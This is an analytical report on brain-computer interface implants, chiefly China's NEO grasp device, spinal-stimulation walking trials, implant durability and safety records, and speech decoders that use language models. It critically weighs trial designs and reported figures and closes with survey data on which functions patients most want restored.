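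In the table, "complete" means that doctors found no movement or feeling below the injury. All the patients received spinal stimulation.

| Trial | Patients | Injury and time since | Brain signals | Best reported walking | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorach and colleagues | 1 | Incomplete, 10 years | Two implants outside the dura | Stairs and ramps with the system on; 10 m on crutches with it off | About a year |
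| Fudan | 4 | Grade not published; 2 years for Lin | Two thin electrodes | Over 5 m in a standing frame (Lin, day 14) | One year |
| Xuanwu | 3 planned, 1 described | Complete, about 5 years | Electrodes outside the dura | Braces and crutches, distance not stated | Over a year |
| Zhejiang Provincial People's Hospital | 1 described | Paralysed legs, time not stated | Scalp cap | 200 m | Under a year |
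| Shanghai Tongji | 1 | Complete, about 6 months | Scalp cap | Walking with the system, distance not stated | Not stated |
| Second Affiliated Hospital, Zhejiang | Over 20 | Varied; about 5 months for Jin | None | Walking with a stick (Jin) | About 18 months for Jin |

Stimulation alone can help even when an injury seems complete, because some nerve fibres often survive but carry signals too weak to move a muscle. eHangzhou's *Chinese neural interface technology helps paralyzed Russian girl regain ability to walk* (2026) explains that the Zhejiang device amplifies these signals. The review *Expanding Indications for Epidural Spinal Cord Stimulation in Spinal Cord Injury* describes three people with complete paralysis who stood and walked within a day using stimulation without a brain link. The speed of the Fudan results is therefore not evidence that the brain link caused them.

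Switching the whole system off also doesn't show what the brain link adds, because it removes the stimulation too. When Lorach and colleagues did this early in their trial, the man immediately lost the ability to step. Their more useful comparison kept the same stimulation but triggered it with motion sensors on his feet. His gait was closer to normal with the brain link, and he said the sensors often triggered the stimulation at the wrong moment. This is good evidence that brain control improved the timing, though only in one man, who knew which system he was using.

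The Chinese teams could run a stricter version of this test by leaving the stimulation on and varying only the trigger, which could be live brain signals, a fixed rhythm, foot sensors or a recording of the patient's commands from another day. The recording would deliver realistic pulses unconnected to what the patient was trying to do at that moment. If the triggers were tested in random order and the people scoring the videos didn't know which one was in use, a clear advantage for live signals would be hard to explain by stimulation or training. Teams using an exoskeleton would also need to measure how much force its motors supplied.

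Lasting recovery is harder to test, because a patient who has relearned a movement cannot start over with another method. A test needs separate groups that receive the same stimulation and practice for the same number of hours, with the brain link used in only one group. The hours matter a great deal. Xuanwu's plan comes to about 260 hours over a year. Lin trained for nearly seven hours a day, and at that rate he would have done almost 100 hours in two weeks, about as much as the Swiss participant could have done in 15 weeks. Sivan and colleagues cite an animal study in which brain-controlled stimulation led to better recovery than continuous stimulation, but no comparable trial in people has settled the question. Claims that NEO's users regain hand function are hard to test for the same reason.

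A Chinese trial that began in 2026 could at least provide a baseline for judging brain implants. Tsinghua University's *Epidural Spinal Cord Stimulation Multi-Center Clinical Study Launched* (2026) describes the trial, which tests spinal stimulation at several hospitals in people with long-standing injuries and no voluntary leg movement. If many of them walk, a brain implant will have to offer a further benefit, such as better control on stairs, to justify operating at a second site. The case for an implant would be strongest in patients with no surviving fibres for the stimulation to amplify.

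## Registration trials and the first commercial patients

Neuracle's NEO is the only Chinese implant of this kind that has completed a registration trial and gone on sale. It detects when a paralysed person wants to grasp something, which is a simpler task than decoding speech or steering a wheelchair.

### How NEO detects a grasp

*Reclaiming Motor Functions after Complete Spinal Cord Injury* (Liu, Shan and colleagues, 2024) describes the first patient, who had been unable to grasp since a car accident more than ten years earlier. Before the operation in October 2023, doctors at Xuanwu Hospital in Beijing scanned his brain while he imagined grasping and while other people moved his hand, and used the scans to decide where to put the electrodes. Surgeons then stitched eight contacts to the dura, four over the area that controls movement and four over the area that receives touch signals.

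This decoder only has to distinguish grasping from resting, so eight contacts are enough, though they would be far too few for speech. An air-driven glove closes the man's hand when he imagines grasping and opens it when he imagines relaxing.

An imagined grasp weakens the slower rhythms in the signal (15 to 50 cycles a second) and strengthens faster ones (55 to 95). The decoder summarises these changes in a covariance matrix, a table of how strongly the signals at different contacts and frequencies rise and fall together. It compares two such tables, *A* and *B*, with a measure of distance:

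*d*(*A*, *B*) = √(Σ (log *λᵢ*)²)

The eigenvalues *λᵢ* of *A*⁻¹*B* are, roughly, the ratios between the two tables. With one contact and one frequency band, each table is a single number, the power of the signal. Suppose the power is 4 units at rest and 8 during an imagined grasp. The distance is log(8/4), or about 0.69. If the signal later becomes three times as powerful, the values rise to 12 and 24, but the distance is still 0.69. A simpler decoder that closed the glove whenever the power rose above 6 would now close it while the man was resting.

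A simple statistical classifier turns the table into a probability of grasping, and a hidden Markov model smooths the result over time, much as in the Swiss walking system.

After ten minutes of calibration, the decoder was right 94% of the time, compared with 77% for guessing. The F1 score, a stricter measure that runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed grasps and false alarms, began at 0.8 and passed 0.9 after three months. With scalp electrodes on the same man, the F1 score was only 0.16, so the implant gave a far better signal for him. The system took 1.23 seconds on average to respond. In one test, he had ten seconds to move an object across a small board. He succeeded every time with the system and 35% of the time without it.

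NEO does not use a language model. *The first invasive brain-machine interface medical device approved for market*, an English version of the NMPA's notice, lists the commercial product's parts, and its software consists of programs for decoding, testing and clinical management. Neuracle hopes to decode language eventually, but that work still has to go through development, trials and registration, according to 虎嗅网's *全球首例获批植入式脑机接口NEO完成商业化手术，面向脊髓损伤患者* (2026), which draws on the company's prospectus. NEO's approval therefore supports the case for brain implants in general, but not for those that use LLMs.

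### The trial of 32 people

The approval covers a narrow group. *国产侵入式脑机接口获批上市，实现全球首发* (2026), a stockbroker's note, gives the conditions. Patients must be 18 to 60, with a grade A to C injury between the second and sixth segments of the neck. They must have been diagnosed more than a year ago and been stable for at least six months. They must be unable to grasp but still have some use of the upper arm, because the glove can close a hand around a cup but can't lift the cup to the mouth.

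The registration trial accepted people aged up to 65. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A Clinical Trial to Evaluate the Safety and Efficacy of an Implantable*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes 32 people who would all receive the implant, with no control group. Nobody was blinded, so the patients and the people testing them knew they had the implant. Huashan and Xuanwu hospitals led the trial, which ran at 11 centres.

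The researchers measured hand function with the Action Research Arm Test (ARAT). It has 19 tasks, such as lifting wooden blocks, pouring water and picking up small metal balls. An examiner scores each task from 0 (impossible) to 3 (normal), so the maximum for one arm is 57.

According to Syfrah (2025), which also reproduces the registration, the main measure of benefit was the share of patients whose grasping improved enough after three months. The trial compared each patient's score with the glove under brain control to their score without help before surgery, and all 32 improved enough. This shows that the system works in a range of people at several hospitals, which the study of one man could not show.

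But the trial compared a hand in a powered glove with a hand that could barely grip, so the gloved hand could easily do better. The comparison also doesn't show that the glove needed a brain implant. To enter the trial, participants had to be able to bring a hand to their mouth, even if with some difficulty, so some could probably have worked the glove by pressing a large switch with the other arm. A switch would occupy that arm, and patients may well prefer the implant, but the trial did not compare the two.

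The other main outcome was safety. 虎嗅网 reports no adverse events related to the device and no device faults. This is reassuring about common problems, but if a complication affects one patient in 100, there is about a 72% chance that none of the 32 patients in the trial would have it. Doctors also have to judge whether an event is related to the device, and they might attribute a wound infection to the surgery instead.

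These results were reported in the prospectus and hospital announcements, and there appears to be no journal paper on the 32 patients. Readers therefore can't see each patient's scores or how the investigators decided which adverse events were related to the device.

### Improvement without the glove

More surprisingly, many patients also improved in tests with the device switched off. According to 虎嗅网, 20 of the 32 patients gained at least six ARAT points in one bare hand after three months, and 22 did after six months. 上海科技's *上海首例NEO脑机接口植入患者术后两周年，他的生活有了哪些变化？* (2026) gives 81.3% after 12 months, which works out to 26 of 32. With so few patients, the true rate among similar people could plausibly lie between 65% and 91%.

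Six points is a real but limited improvement, and someone who meets the threshold may still need help to eat. A patient could gain six points by lifting two objects normally after being unable to lift either, or by partly managing six tasks that were impossible before.

Mao Ying, Huashan's president, presented the 81.3% again at a conference in Shanghai in December 2026, along with a mean gain of 20.56 points in hand function. Yicai Global's *China’s Brain–Computer Interface Sector Gains Momentum as 120 Patients Live With Implants* (2026) does not name the scale, but it is probably the ARAT, which the trial used for the 81.3%. The gain is too large to be from one hand's score on the test's grasping tasks alone, which total only 18 points.

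It is also unclear whether the average covers all 32 patients or only the 26 who improved significantly, but it probably covers all of them. ARAT scores are whole numbers, and a total gain of 658 points shared among 32 people gives an average of 20.56, which no whole-number total shared among 26 people can produce. If the average does cover everyone, the 26 must have gained an average of at least 24 points, because the six who missed the threshold can have gained no more than five each.

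If the 20.56 points refer to one bare hand, the result is remarkable, at more than two-fifths of the whole scale. Over nine months, the first patient gained 16 points in his right hand, which he trained with the implant, and 27 points across both hands. The trial patients may have done better because their injuries were less severe or because they trained harder. But the 20.56 could also be the sum of both hands, or a score with the glove on. Huashan could clarify this by publishing the name of the scale, its maximum score and the patients' scores before surgery.

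### Why a bare hand might recover

If a patient regained any grip without the glove, it would mean that NEO can help the nervous system recover as well as work around the injury. The patient could also use that grip in the shower, in bed or when the glove breaks. But if the benefit comes mainly from training, some patients might get it without an operation on the skull, which would be awkward for the makers of implants.

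Neuracle says NEO makes practice more effective. In ordinary therapy, a therapist or a machine may move the hand when the patient isn't trying to move it. With NEO, the hand moves because the patient tried, and they then see and feel it close. 财联社's *冲刺“脑机接口第一股”，博睿康科创板ipo拟融资25亿元* (2026) reports the company's claim that this aligns intention and feedback precisely in time, and that repetition reactivates and reshapes the pathways between brain and hand. "Precisely" is an overstatement, because the system took over a second to respond in its first patient. As in the walking trials, the pathways being strengthened could be nerve fibres that survived the injury.

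That patient also showed some physical evidence of change. The researchers sent small electric pulses into three nerves in his right arm and recorded the brain's response through the implant. Over nine months, the response to the median nerve, which serves much of the hand, grew stronger at most of the implant's contacts. The response to the radial nerve, whose fibres enter the spinal cord slightly higher up, hardly changed. Expectation alone is unlikely to produce this pattern, which suggests that more signals were reaching the brain but doesn't explain why.

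Ordinary rehabilitation could explain the improvement. According to Fudan University, the trial patients' recovery had been stalled for three to four years, so it is unlikely that so many would have improved without any new treatment. But they also trained intensively with the implant. Mao said that patients trained for six hours a day for more than a month before they saw marked results, or about 180 hours in the first month. Few people get that much therapy years after an injury. The slow rise from 20 patients to 22 and then 26 would be expected if practice was responsible, whether or not the brain controlled the glove.

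Practice may also have prepared some patients for the test itself. 上海科技 reports that Dong, who received NEO at Huashan in November 2024, before the registration trial began, uses the system for about an hour and a half a day. He then practises without the glove on blocks, cylinders, glass beads and small steel balls, which are very similar to the objects used in the ARAT. Picking up a steel ball is a useful skill, but higher ARAT scores may overstate improvement in everyday tasks such as buttoning a shirt.

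Expectation could also have raised the scores. People who have had brain surgery in a famous trial may try harder at the second test than at the first, and an examiner who knows about the implant may be more generous in judging whether a movement looks normal. Medicines can affect the results too. In the sixth month, the first patient was taking two drugs for muscle spasms, and his movement and sensation scores fell noticeably.

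The gains in his left hand suggest that these other causes may account for much of his improvement. The electrodes were on the left side of his brain and he trained his right hand, which gained 16 points, but his left hand also gained 11. Training one hand can help the other to some extent, but the gap would probably have been wider if most of the improvement had come from brain-controlled practice.

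Trials can produce stronger evidence than this without a separate control group. *Non-invasive spinal cord electrical stimulation for arm and hand function* tested stimulation through the skin of the neck in people with long-standing injuries. All of them received the stimulation, and the researchers compared its effects with those of an equal period of rehabilitation alone in the same people. Neuracle could have asked its patients to train with an ordinary glove for six hours a day for a few months before surgery. If their recovery had truly plateaued, their scores would have barely changed, and a later rise would have been much stronger evidence for NEO.

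*A Noninvasive Neuroprosthesis Augments Hand Grasp Force* (Thorsen, Dalla Costa and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial of a device that needs no implant. It picks up weak muscle signals and stimulates the muscles to strengthen the grip. Twenty-seven people with neck injuries had 12 two-hour training sessions with the device, and took the ARAT with and without it, both before and after training. This design separates the immediate help the device gives from any lasting effect of practising with it. NEO's main outcome combined the two effects, because it compared an assisted score after training with an unassisted score before training.

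The gains without the glove probably have more than one cause. They look too common to be chance or natural healing in people whose recovery had stalled for years, and the nerve tests suggest that at least one patient's nervous system changed. It is unknown how much of this required an implant.

### The first sales

In the four months between approval and the first sale, Neuracle had to make the first batch, and Huashan had to register a price, admit the device to the hospital and screen patients. On 13 July 2026, Huashan issued the first prescription and operated the same day. The patient, surnamed Xu, had injured his spinal cord in a car accident ten years earlier.

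In early October, Beijing Business Today (2026) reported figures that Neuracle had given the Shanghai stock exchange. The company had sold 13 sets and had more than 70 firm or prospective orders, but surgeons had implanted only eight of the sets sold. The number of commercial implants reached 12 by early November and 14 by 5 December.

That is about one operation every ten days. The registration trial went faster. It began in late May 2025, and all 32 patients must have had their operations by early November for 12-month results to be available a year later. Trial participants did not pay for the device, and the hospitals already had teams ready. Commercial patients have to find a hospital that offers NEO, meet the conditions, find the money and commit to months of training.

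Xu can now pick up objects and pour water with the glove, and Jiefang Daily (2026) reports that he can also eat a kumquat by himself. However, press accounts of the commercial patients do not include ARAT scores. These patients' results will be a better guide to how NEO performs in ordinary use than the trial's, provided that Neuracle reports on all of them and not only those who do well.

### Was it a world first?

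Reuters called NEO's approval the world's first for commercial use of a BCI, and Scientific American's *China just approved its first brain implant for commercial use* also called it a world first. Whether this is true depends on what counts as a BCI.

By the broad definition, a BCI is any device that records brain activity and uses a computer to act on it. The RNS System, made by the American company NeuroPace, does this for people with epilepsy. Electrodes inside the skull detect the abnormal activity that precedes or begins a seizure, and the implant responds with electrical pulses. The US regulator approved it in 2013, more than 12 years before NEO, so by this definition NEO was not the first BCI to be approved.

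On the narrow definition, a BCI has to decode what the user intends and turn it into an output, such as a cursor movement or a closing glove. RNS doesn't qualify, because its users don't intend the activity it detects and control nothing with it. Paradromics' *China's Recent Developments and What They Mean for the U.S* draws the line here. Paradromics is an American company developing a rival implant with penetrating electrodes, so it has little reason to flatter Neuracle, yet its definition supports the Chinese claim. (The article is less reliable on dates. It puts the approval of both RNS and deep brain stimulators in the late 1990s, which is right only for the stimulators.)

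The narrow definition is closer to what most people mean by a BCI, but Neuracle can't use it consistently. The company is also testing a version of NEO for epilepsy that detects abnormal activity and responds with stimulation, much as RNS does, so Neuracle can't count that version as a BCI without counting RNS as one too.

A closer American precedent is a film of 1,024 surface electrodes made by the BCI company Precision Neuroscience, which received US clearance for it in April 2025. The clearance covers short-term use to record from and stimulate the brain, not long-term control of a device. NEO therefore appears to be the first long-term implant approved for general sale that decodes intended movement to control an external device.

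China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026) goes much further, calling NEO the first approved commercial implant in the highest-risk category of medical device. Taken literally, this is wrong, because pacemakers are in that category and have been on sale for decades. Reuters added to the confusion by saying that an invasive BCI's electrodes go directly into the brain, although NEO's stay outside the dura.

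### The devices behind NEO

Hong Bo, a Tsinghua professor who co-wrote the study of NEO's first patient, described the progress of other Chinese devices at a briefing in November 2026. The table combines his account in Yicai (2026) with later figures for NEO.

| Device | Electrodes | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| NEO (Neuracle) | Outside the dura | Approved in March 2026; 14 commercial implants by 5 December |
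| Beinao-1 (NeuCyber) | Outside the dura | All patients enrolled in the registration trial; application planned for 2027 |
| NeuroXess's fully implanted system | On the brain, beneath the dura | Registration trial since July 2026; in special review |
| Zhiran Medical's 100-channel system | Penetrating | Trial at 11 institutions since May 2026 |
| StairMed's implant | Penetrating | 42 long-term implants; registration stage not given |

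Beinao-1 is closest to following NEO. More than 40 people have received it across all its trials. Hong did not say whether the planned application covers movement, speech or both.

According to Hong, StairMed has the most long-term patients of any company with penetrating electrodes. But the number of patients doesn't measure how close a company is to approval, because patients in feasibility trials count the same as those in registration trials.

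NeuroXess entered special review in July 2026. In *China's first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway* (Qi, 2026), Li Xiaojian, a professor who also founded a BCI company, says the channel bypasses routine evaluation procedures, but NeuroXess still has to complete its trial. NEO was approved 19 months after entering the channel and about ten months after starting its registration trial. At the same pace, NeuroXess would be approved between May 2027 and February 2028, but its electrodes go beneath the dura, so the regulator may want more evidence of safety.

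NeuroXess is best known for decoding Mandarin, but the system it has put forward is for restoring hand movement, so approval would not allow the company to sell a speech implant.

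## Long-term use, durability and safety

NEO's registration trial has followed its patients for a year, but someone who gets an implant at 30 may want it to work for decades. Bleeding and seizures tend to occur within days of surgery, while scarring, worn-out parts and fading signals take months or years to appear. Most of the evidence on these slower problems comes from American and Dutch patients, who have had their implants much longer than most Chinese patients.

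### What can go wrong

| Problem | Surface electrodes | Penetrating electrodes |
|---|---|---|
| Infection | Depends largely on whether a cable or socket passes through the skin | The same, but germs have a path into the brain tissue |
| Bleeding | Outside the brain or on its surface | Also inside the tissue, where electrodes can cut small vessels |
| Scar tissue | Builds up between the electrode and the brain | Surrounds the electrode and separates it from nearby cells |
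| Movement | A small shift matters little, because each contact averages over many cells | A tiny shift can lose a cell, and flexible threads can slip out |
| Signal drift | Usually slower | Usually faster |
| Removal | Usually simpler | Can pull tissue out with the electrode |

The longest safety record for penetrating electrodes comes from BrainGate, an American research programme. *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study* (Rubin, Ajiboye and colleagues, 2023) covers every adverse event in 14 people who received implants between 2004 and 2021 and had them for a combined 33 years. It linked 68 of the 342 events to the device, and six of those were serious. None of the 68 caused a death or permanent disability, and no infection reached the brain. But because the study included only 14 people, the true risk of a brain infection could be as high as 19%.

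About half of the 68 events were skin problems around the incision or the pedestal, a metal socket that passes through the scalp to connect a cable. The newer Chinese implants are wireless and have no socket, so they should avoid many of these problems. But if a sealed implant becomes infected, surgeons often have to remove it.

Two BrainGate participants had seizures four days after surgery, one of them after a small bleed around an electrode array. Both had earlier head injuries, which probably raised their risk. Many Chinese patients may share this risk, since a crash that breaks the neck can easily injure the brain too.

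Removal was not always simple either. In one woman, the array came out with a piece of tissue up to 7 millimetres long that included some of the brain's surface. She went home the next day with no apparent harm. In another participant, the dura had stuck to the brain so firmly that the surgeons stopped looking for the last of the wires. Replacing an early implant with a better one could carry the same risks.

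Penetrating electrodes can nevertheless keep working for years. In *Performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in people with implanted brain–computer interfaces*, Hahn and colleagues (2026) found that most of the arrays in 14 BrainGate participants still recorded signals from which intended movement could be decoded, for up to 7.3 years. A 2025 preprint of the study reported that an average of 35.6% of electrodes picked up nerve-cell spikes, and that this share fell by only 7% over the study. An array can therefore be useful even when most of its electrodes record no spikes. These arrays were made of rigid silicon, so the result may not hold for StairMed's flexible threads.

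Flexible electrode threads can slip out of the brain after surgery. This happened in 2024 to Noland Arbaugh, the first patient of Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain implant company. Its implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads. In the weeks after Arbaugh's surgery that January, many of the threads slipped out (about 85% of them, according to later press reports), and his control of the computer cursor got worse. Neuralink disclosed this in May. Its engineers changed the software to make better use of the remaining signals, without replacing the threads, and Arbaugh later beat his earlier speed.

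In the second patient's operation, surgeons reduced the brain's movement and left a smaller gap between the implant and the brain's surface. Neuralink said in August 2024 that none of his threads had retracted. By January 2026 the company had 21 trial participants, according to 科技区角's *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (2026). The number of working threads in each participant would be much better evidence than the first two cases.

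Zhiran Medical, a Chinese developer testing a penetrating implant, told Workers' Daily (2026) that linear flexible electrodes easily shift or come out. It said its own design, inspired by paper cutting, deforms with the brain and has completely solved this problem. The trial of its device began only in May 2026, so it is too early to confirm a complete solution.

Sometimes the brain changes while the implant stays the same. In *Longevity of a Brain-Computer Interface for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*, Vansteensel, Leinders and colleagues (2024) followed a Dutch woman who received surface electrodes beneath the dura in 2015. She attempted hand movements to produce a "click", which she used to spell words and call her carers. After ALS left her unable to control an eye tracker, the implant was her only communication device for more than three years, and for a time it was on for 20 to 24 hours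 a day.

After about six years, a woman with ALS could no longer click reliably using her brain implant. Scans showed that her brain had shrunk far more than healthy ageing would explain, probably leaving a growing gap between its surface and the electrodes fixed to her skull. But the same electrodes still picked up a clear signal when someone brushed her hand, so a hardware fault was unlikely. The disease had probably made it harder for her to produce the signal for an attempted movement. This could also happen to Chinese patients with ALS, and better electrodes would not necessarily prevent it.

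Surgeons also replaced her implant's battery unit in 2020 because the researchers expected that replacements would soon be unavailable. NEO gets its power through a coil and NeuroXess's battery is rechargeable, but both depend on a company to supply parts and update software. The Economic Observer reports that in China it is unsettled who would maintain an implant if its maker went bankrupt.

### The Chinese record

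By December 2026, about 120 people in China had been living with an implant for more than a month, according to Yicai Global. The count includes only people whose device is still in place, as 科技区角 explains, so it does not show how many implants surgeons have removed.

Developers report 44 Beinao-1 implants, 42 from StairMed, 32 in NEO's registration trial and the first 12 commercial NEO implants. These add up to 130, more than the "about 120" figure, even without NeuroXess's patients. The difference is partly because "about 120" is rounded and some of these people had surgery too recently to be counted. Removals could also explain part of it, but there appears to be no published count of them.

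The Chinese Institute for Brain Research reported in October 2026 that the longest Beinao-1 implantation had passed 20 months and that "cumulative safe operating time" exceeded 170,000 hours (Liu Qiyu, 2026, *China's Brain-Computer Interface Ambitions Meet the Test of Reality*). That averages about 160 days for each of the 44 patients.

A total like this is a poor measure of durability, because a hundred people with an implant for a week produce about as many hours as one person with an implant for two years. Researchers could learn from the hundred how often the operation goes wrong, but they would need the two-year case to learn whether the device lasts.

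The 170,000 hours also seem to be time since implantation rather than time in use. In June, Workers' Daily reported nearly 30 implants and more than 70,000 hours. The total then rose by about 100,000 hours in roughly four months, or about 22 hours a day per patient. Nobody trains that much, so the institute is probably counting all or nearly all the hours since surgery.

If so, at most about a dozen people can have had Beinao-1 for a year by the end of October. Each would have contributed about 5,600 hours by 20 June, so a dozen would account for nearly all of the June figure of 70,000 hours. The evidence on Beinao-1's second year must therefore come from very few patients.

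StairMed's figures are more informative because they separate the time a device is implanted from the time it is used. In October 2026 the company reported more than 5,000 days of implantation and more than 10,000 hours of brain control, according to 第一财经's *阶梯医疗已累计完成42例长期植入* (2026). Across 42 implants, that averages about four months per patient and two hours of use a day. Beinao-1's hours seem to include all the time since implantation, and by that method StairMed's total would be about 120,000 hours.

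Neither developer appears to have published a list of adverse events, removals or lost signals. Beinao-1's patients have had their implants for a combined 19 years. At the rate in the BrainGate study, that would mean three or four serious device-related events. Beinao-1's patients might do better, because their electrodes stay outside the dura and no socket passes through the skin. But they have had three times as many operations as the BrainGate group, and surgery is when many of the serious problems arise. It would be impressive if they had no serious events, and the institute could easily publish that record.

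The longest-followed Chinese patient is the man who received the first NEO in 2023. Jianwen Zixun (2026), a health news outlet, reports that he can now pick up a sheet of paper between his thumb and index finger without the glove. This improvement in his bare hand does not show whether the electrodes still record well.

It can also be difficult to tell whether the implant caused a problem. Another NEO user, whom Jianwen Zixun calls Xiaoyuan, had a urinary infection and severe leakage after he returned home, and feared that the operation had caused them. Such infections are common in people with spinal cord injuries, and the BrainGate researchers usually classed them as unrelated to the device. His was probably unrelated too, but a developer has an interest in reaching that conclusion. Tu proposes that all implant studies collect the same small set of data, from before surgery until the end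 of use, and that independent reviewers judge the adverse events.

### Nearly two years of speech at home

Casey Harrell, the American ALS patient with four penetrating arrays, has the fullest published record of independent use. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that he used his speech implant for more than 3,800 hours. At first, he needed a researcher present, and he averaged 3.7 hours on the days he used it. Nine months after surgery, his carers began to connect the system themselves, which took about 20 minutes, and his average rose to 9.5 hours. He used it on 364 of the next 397 days and kept a full-time job.

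He produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute, compared with about six when he typed with a mouse controlled by head movements. He started by trying to speak aloud, at about 30 words a minute. Much of his later speed came from switching to moving his face silently, which was also less tiring. Li, the Huashan patient with two StairMed implants, is also faster when silent.

The headline figure of 92% covers all the sentences he rated as accurate or mostly correct. The system got 53.3% of sentences entirely right at the first attempt, and he corrected another 12.9% himself, using his eyes or the cursor. He rated a further 26.1% as mostly correct, which for him meant that at least about two thirds of the words were right.

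The sentences averaged 10.7 words, so a first-time success rate of 53.3% suggests that about 94% of words were right, if errors were independent. That is lower than the 99% he reached when reading sentences from a screen, but he read those more slowly and tried to say them aloud. In silent reading tests, he reached 96.5%.

A sentence rated mostly correct can still badly mislead a listener. One such sentence, "very decision because you will see so many jokes", is obviously garbled, but another, "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", is grammatical, so a listener could not tell which words were wrong. Harrell rated the sentences himself, and the researchers could not check his ratings because only he knew what he had meant to say.

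As Harrell spoke, a neural network estimated the probability of each speech sound every 80 milliseconds, and an n-gram language model helped turn these estimates into words from a 125,000-word vocabulary. When he finished, the system searched again with a larger n-gram model, and an LLM rescored the candidate sentences. With the newer neural decoder, this final step typically took 1.8 seconds, nearly all of it spent running the language models. The LLM only chose between these candidates and did not generate sentences itself.

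Harrell was the study's only participant, the cables passed through his scalp, and the four computers were too bulky for him to use the system away from home. The wireless Chinese implants don't need these cables, but no Chinese team has published a comparable record of home use.

### How a language model helps with drift

A decoder learns which brain signals go with each sound. If scar tissue grows or an electrode shifts, the signals for the same sound change, and the decoder makes more mistakes. The usual remedy is a calibration session, in which the patient reads sentences from a screen so that the new signals can be matched to known sounds. This is tiring, and the patient may have to repeat it often.

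A language model can supply the correct answers during ordinary conversation instead. Suppose a patient asks for pepper, and drift has made the decoder give the first sound a probability of 0.4 for "p" and 0.6 for "b". (These numbers are invented.) The language model prefers "pepper" because "bepper" is not a word, and the patient confirms it. The system converts the confirmed word back into sounds and adjusts the decoder to reduce

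loss = −log P(confirmed sounds | brain signals)

The loss for the first sound alone is −log(0.4), or 0.92. If retraining raises the probability of "p" to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11. The next time the patient says a word with "p", the decoder is more likely to recognise it without help.

Harrell's system did this in the background. After he spoke five or six sentences, it created a small set of adjustments for that day. About two thirds of new sentences went into training and the rest into testing, and the system kept an update only if it improved the test results. Each round also included sentences from three earlier days, which helps the decoder retain what it has learned. Harrell read at most 20 calibration sentences at the start of a day, and could often skip them.

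The decoder got about 98,000 of his sentences right the first time, and reading that many from a screen would have taken him hundreds of hours. But his signals were also unusually stable. The researchers scored how similar each array's pattern of activity was on different days, with 1 meaning identical and 0 meaning unrelated. For three of the four arrays, the score stayed above 0.6 even for days 18 months apart. The researchers also improved the decoder several times during the study. Retraining was therefore only one reason the accuracy lasted, and it might not be enough for a patient whose signals drift faster.

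Decoders that use surface electrodes may need less retraining. In *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control*, a person with ALS used a surface implant to give six spoken commands for three months without recalibration, with a median accuracy of 90.59%. But telling six commands apart is much easier than decoding free speech, so the result doesn't show that a Mandarin decoder would stay accurate for as long.

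Retraining is risky if the system learns from the language model's output without the patient confirming it. In the earlier example, a patient tries to say "Pang" and the system outputs the more common surname "Wang". Using that output as a label would teach the decoder that the signal for "Pang" means "Wang", and each repetition would make the mistake harder to undo. Harrell's system avoided this by learning from sentences he had confirmed.

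Mandarin has an advantage in retraining because the language model's homophone errors do little harm to a syllable decoder. If the model writes "she" instead of "he", both pronounced *tā*, the character is wrong but the syllable is still a correct training label.

Patients may lose the ability to confirm decoded sentences as ALS advances. Harrell rated his sentences mostly by looking at buttons, and a reviewer in the study's *Peer Review File* noted that eye control often fails in late-stage ALS. The Dutch woman lost eye control, and her carers eventually could not tell whether her calls were intentional. A speech implant's signals could fade in the same way while the language model kept producing fluent sentences that the patient had no reliable way to reject.

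### Can a decoder transfer between patients?

Tao Hu said in China Daily that decoding often used to take weeks of calibration for each patient, and that AI lets decoders "generalize across patients". He gave no figures for how much AI has reduced calibration time. A reduction would matter most for people with ALS, who have little energy for training.

The same language model can serve any Mandarin speaker because it is trained on Chinese text, not brain recordings. The neural decoder is harder to transfer between people because brains fold differently, surgeons cannot put electrodes in exactly the same place twice, and no two people share the same nerve cells. Decoders that use surface recordings may transfer better than those that use penetrating electrodes, since surface recordings average over many cells and depend less on any single one.

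NeuroXess's published speech study had only one participant, so it cannot show how well the decoder would work for other patients. The company's first patient with a fully implanted device reached 5.2 bits per second after 17 days of training, though some of that time presumably went to his own learning rather than to calibration. In June 2026, Workers' Daily still described improving decoders across patients as future work for the field, which would build on careful tuning for each person.

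Fast calibration alone would not prove transfer either. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (2024), an earlier study of Harrell, reported 99.6% accuracy with a 50-word vocabulary after 30 minutes of training data. After another 1.4 hours, accuracy was 90.2% with a 125,000-word vocabulary. Training is quicker in English because it has far fewer speech sounds than Mandarin has syllables, but good signals clearly helped as well.

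To test its claim, NeuroXess could train a decoder on data from all its patients except one, then measure its accuracy on the remaining patient after 0, 10 and 60 minutes of calibration. A second decoder, trained only on that patient's data, would show how much the other patients' data had helped. The company would need to repeat this for each patient, with the language model switched off so that its fluent guesses weren't mistaken for transfer between patients. It has operated on more than 50 people, so it may already have enough recordings to do this.

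## What patients want and what users report

NEO helps people grasp objects, and most rival companies demonstrate their implants by having users control cursors, games and wheelchairs. People who might receive an implant often want other things as well. In surveys and interviews, people with spinal cord injuries say that walking, looking after themselves and controlling their bladder and bowels matter a great deal to them. Losing speech seems to be particularly harmful for people with ALS.

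### What people would have surgery for

Lin, Tran and colleagues (2026) surveyed 71 people in the United States online for *Perception of brain-computer interface implantation surgery for motor, sensory, and autonomic restoration*. About half had a spinal cord injury and about half had had a stroke, all more than six months earlier. The researchers recruited them through clinics at the University of California, Irvine, rehabilitation centres, outreach events and support groups. Respondents read a description of an implant with surface electrodes, then rated how likely they would be to have the operation if it restored a particular function.

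| Function restored | Very or moderately likely to have surgery |
|---|---|
| Basic grasp and release | 70% |
| Grasp and fine finger control | 77% |
| Grasp, fine finger control and fine arm control | 82% |
| Standing | 79% |
| Walking at a constant speed | 88% |
| Walking at various speeds and turning | 92% |
| Feeling in the legs | 73% |
| Feeling in the hands and fingers | 82% |
| Feeling in the bladder | 90% |
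| Control of urination and defecation | 98% |

Basic grasp, which NEO offers, attracted the fewest people, and bladder and bowel control attracted the most. But the percentages cover different groups, because people answered only about functions they had lost. NEO's intended users, who cannot grasp at all, might well rate a basic grip more highly. Respondents also never had to choose one function over another. More than 80% called arm movement, leg movement and sensation all "very important", so it is hard to tell what they would give up to get one of them. When the researchers asked what else they wanted back, the most common answer was sexual function, which six people named.

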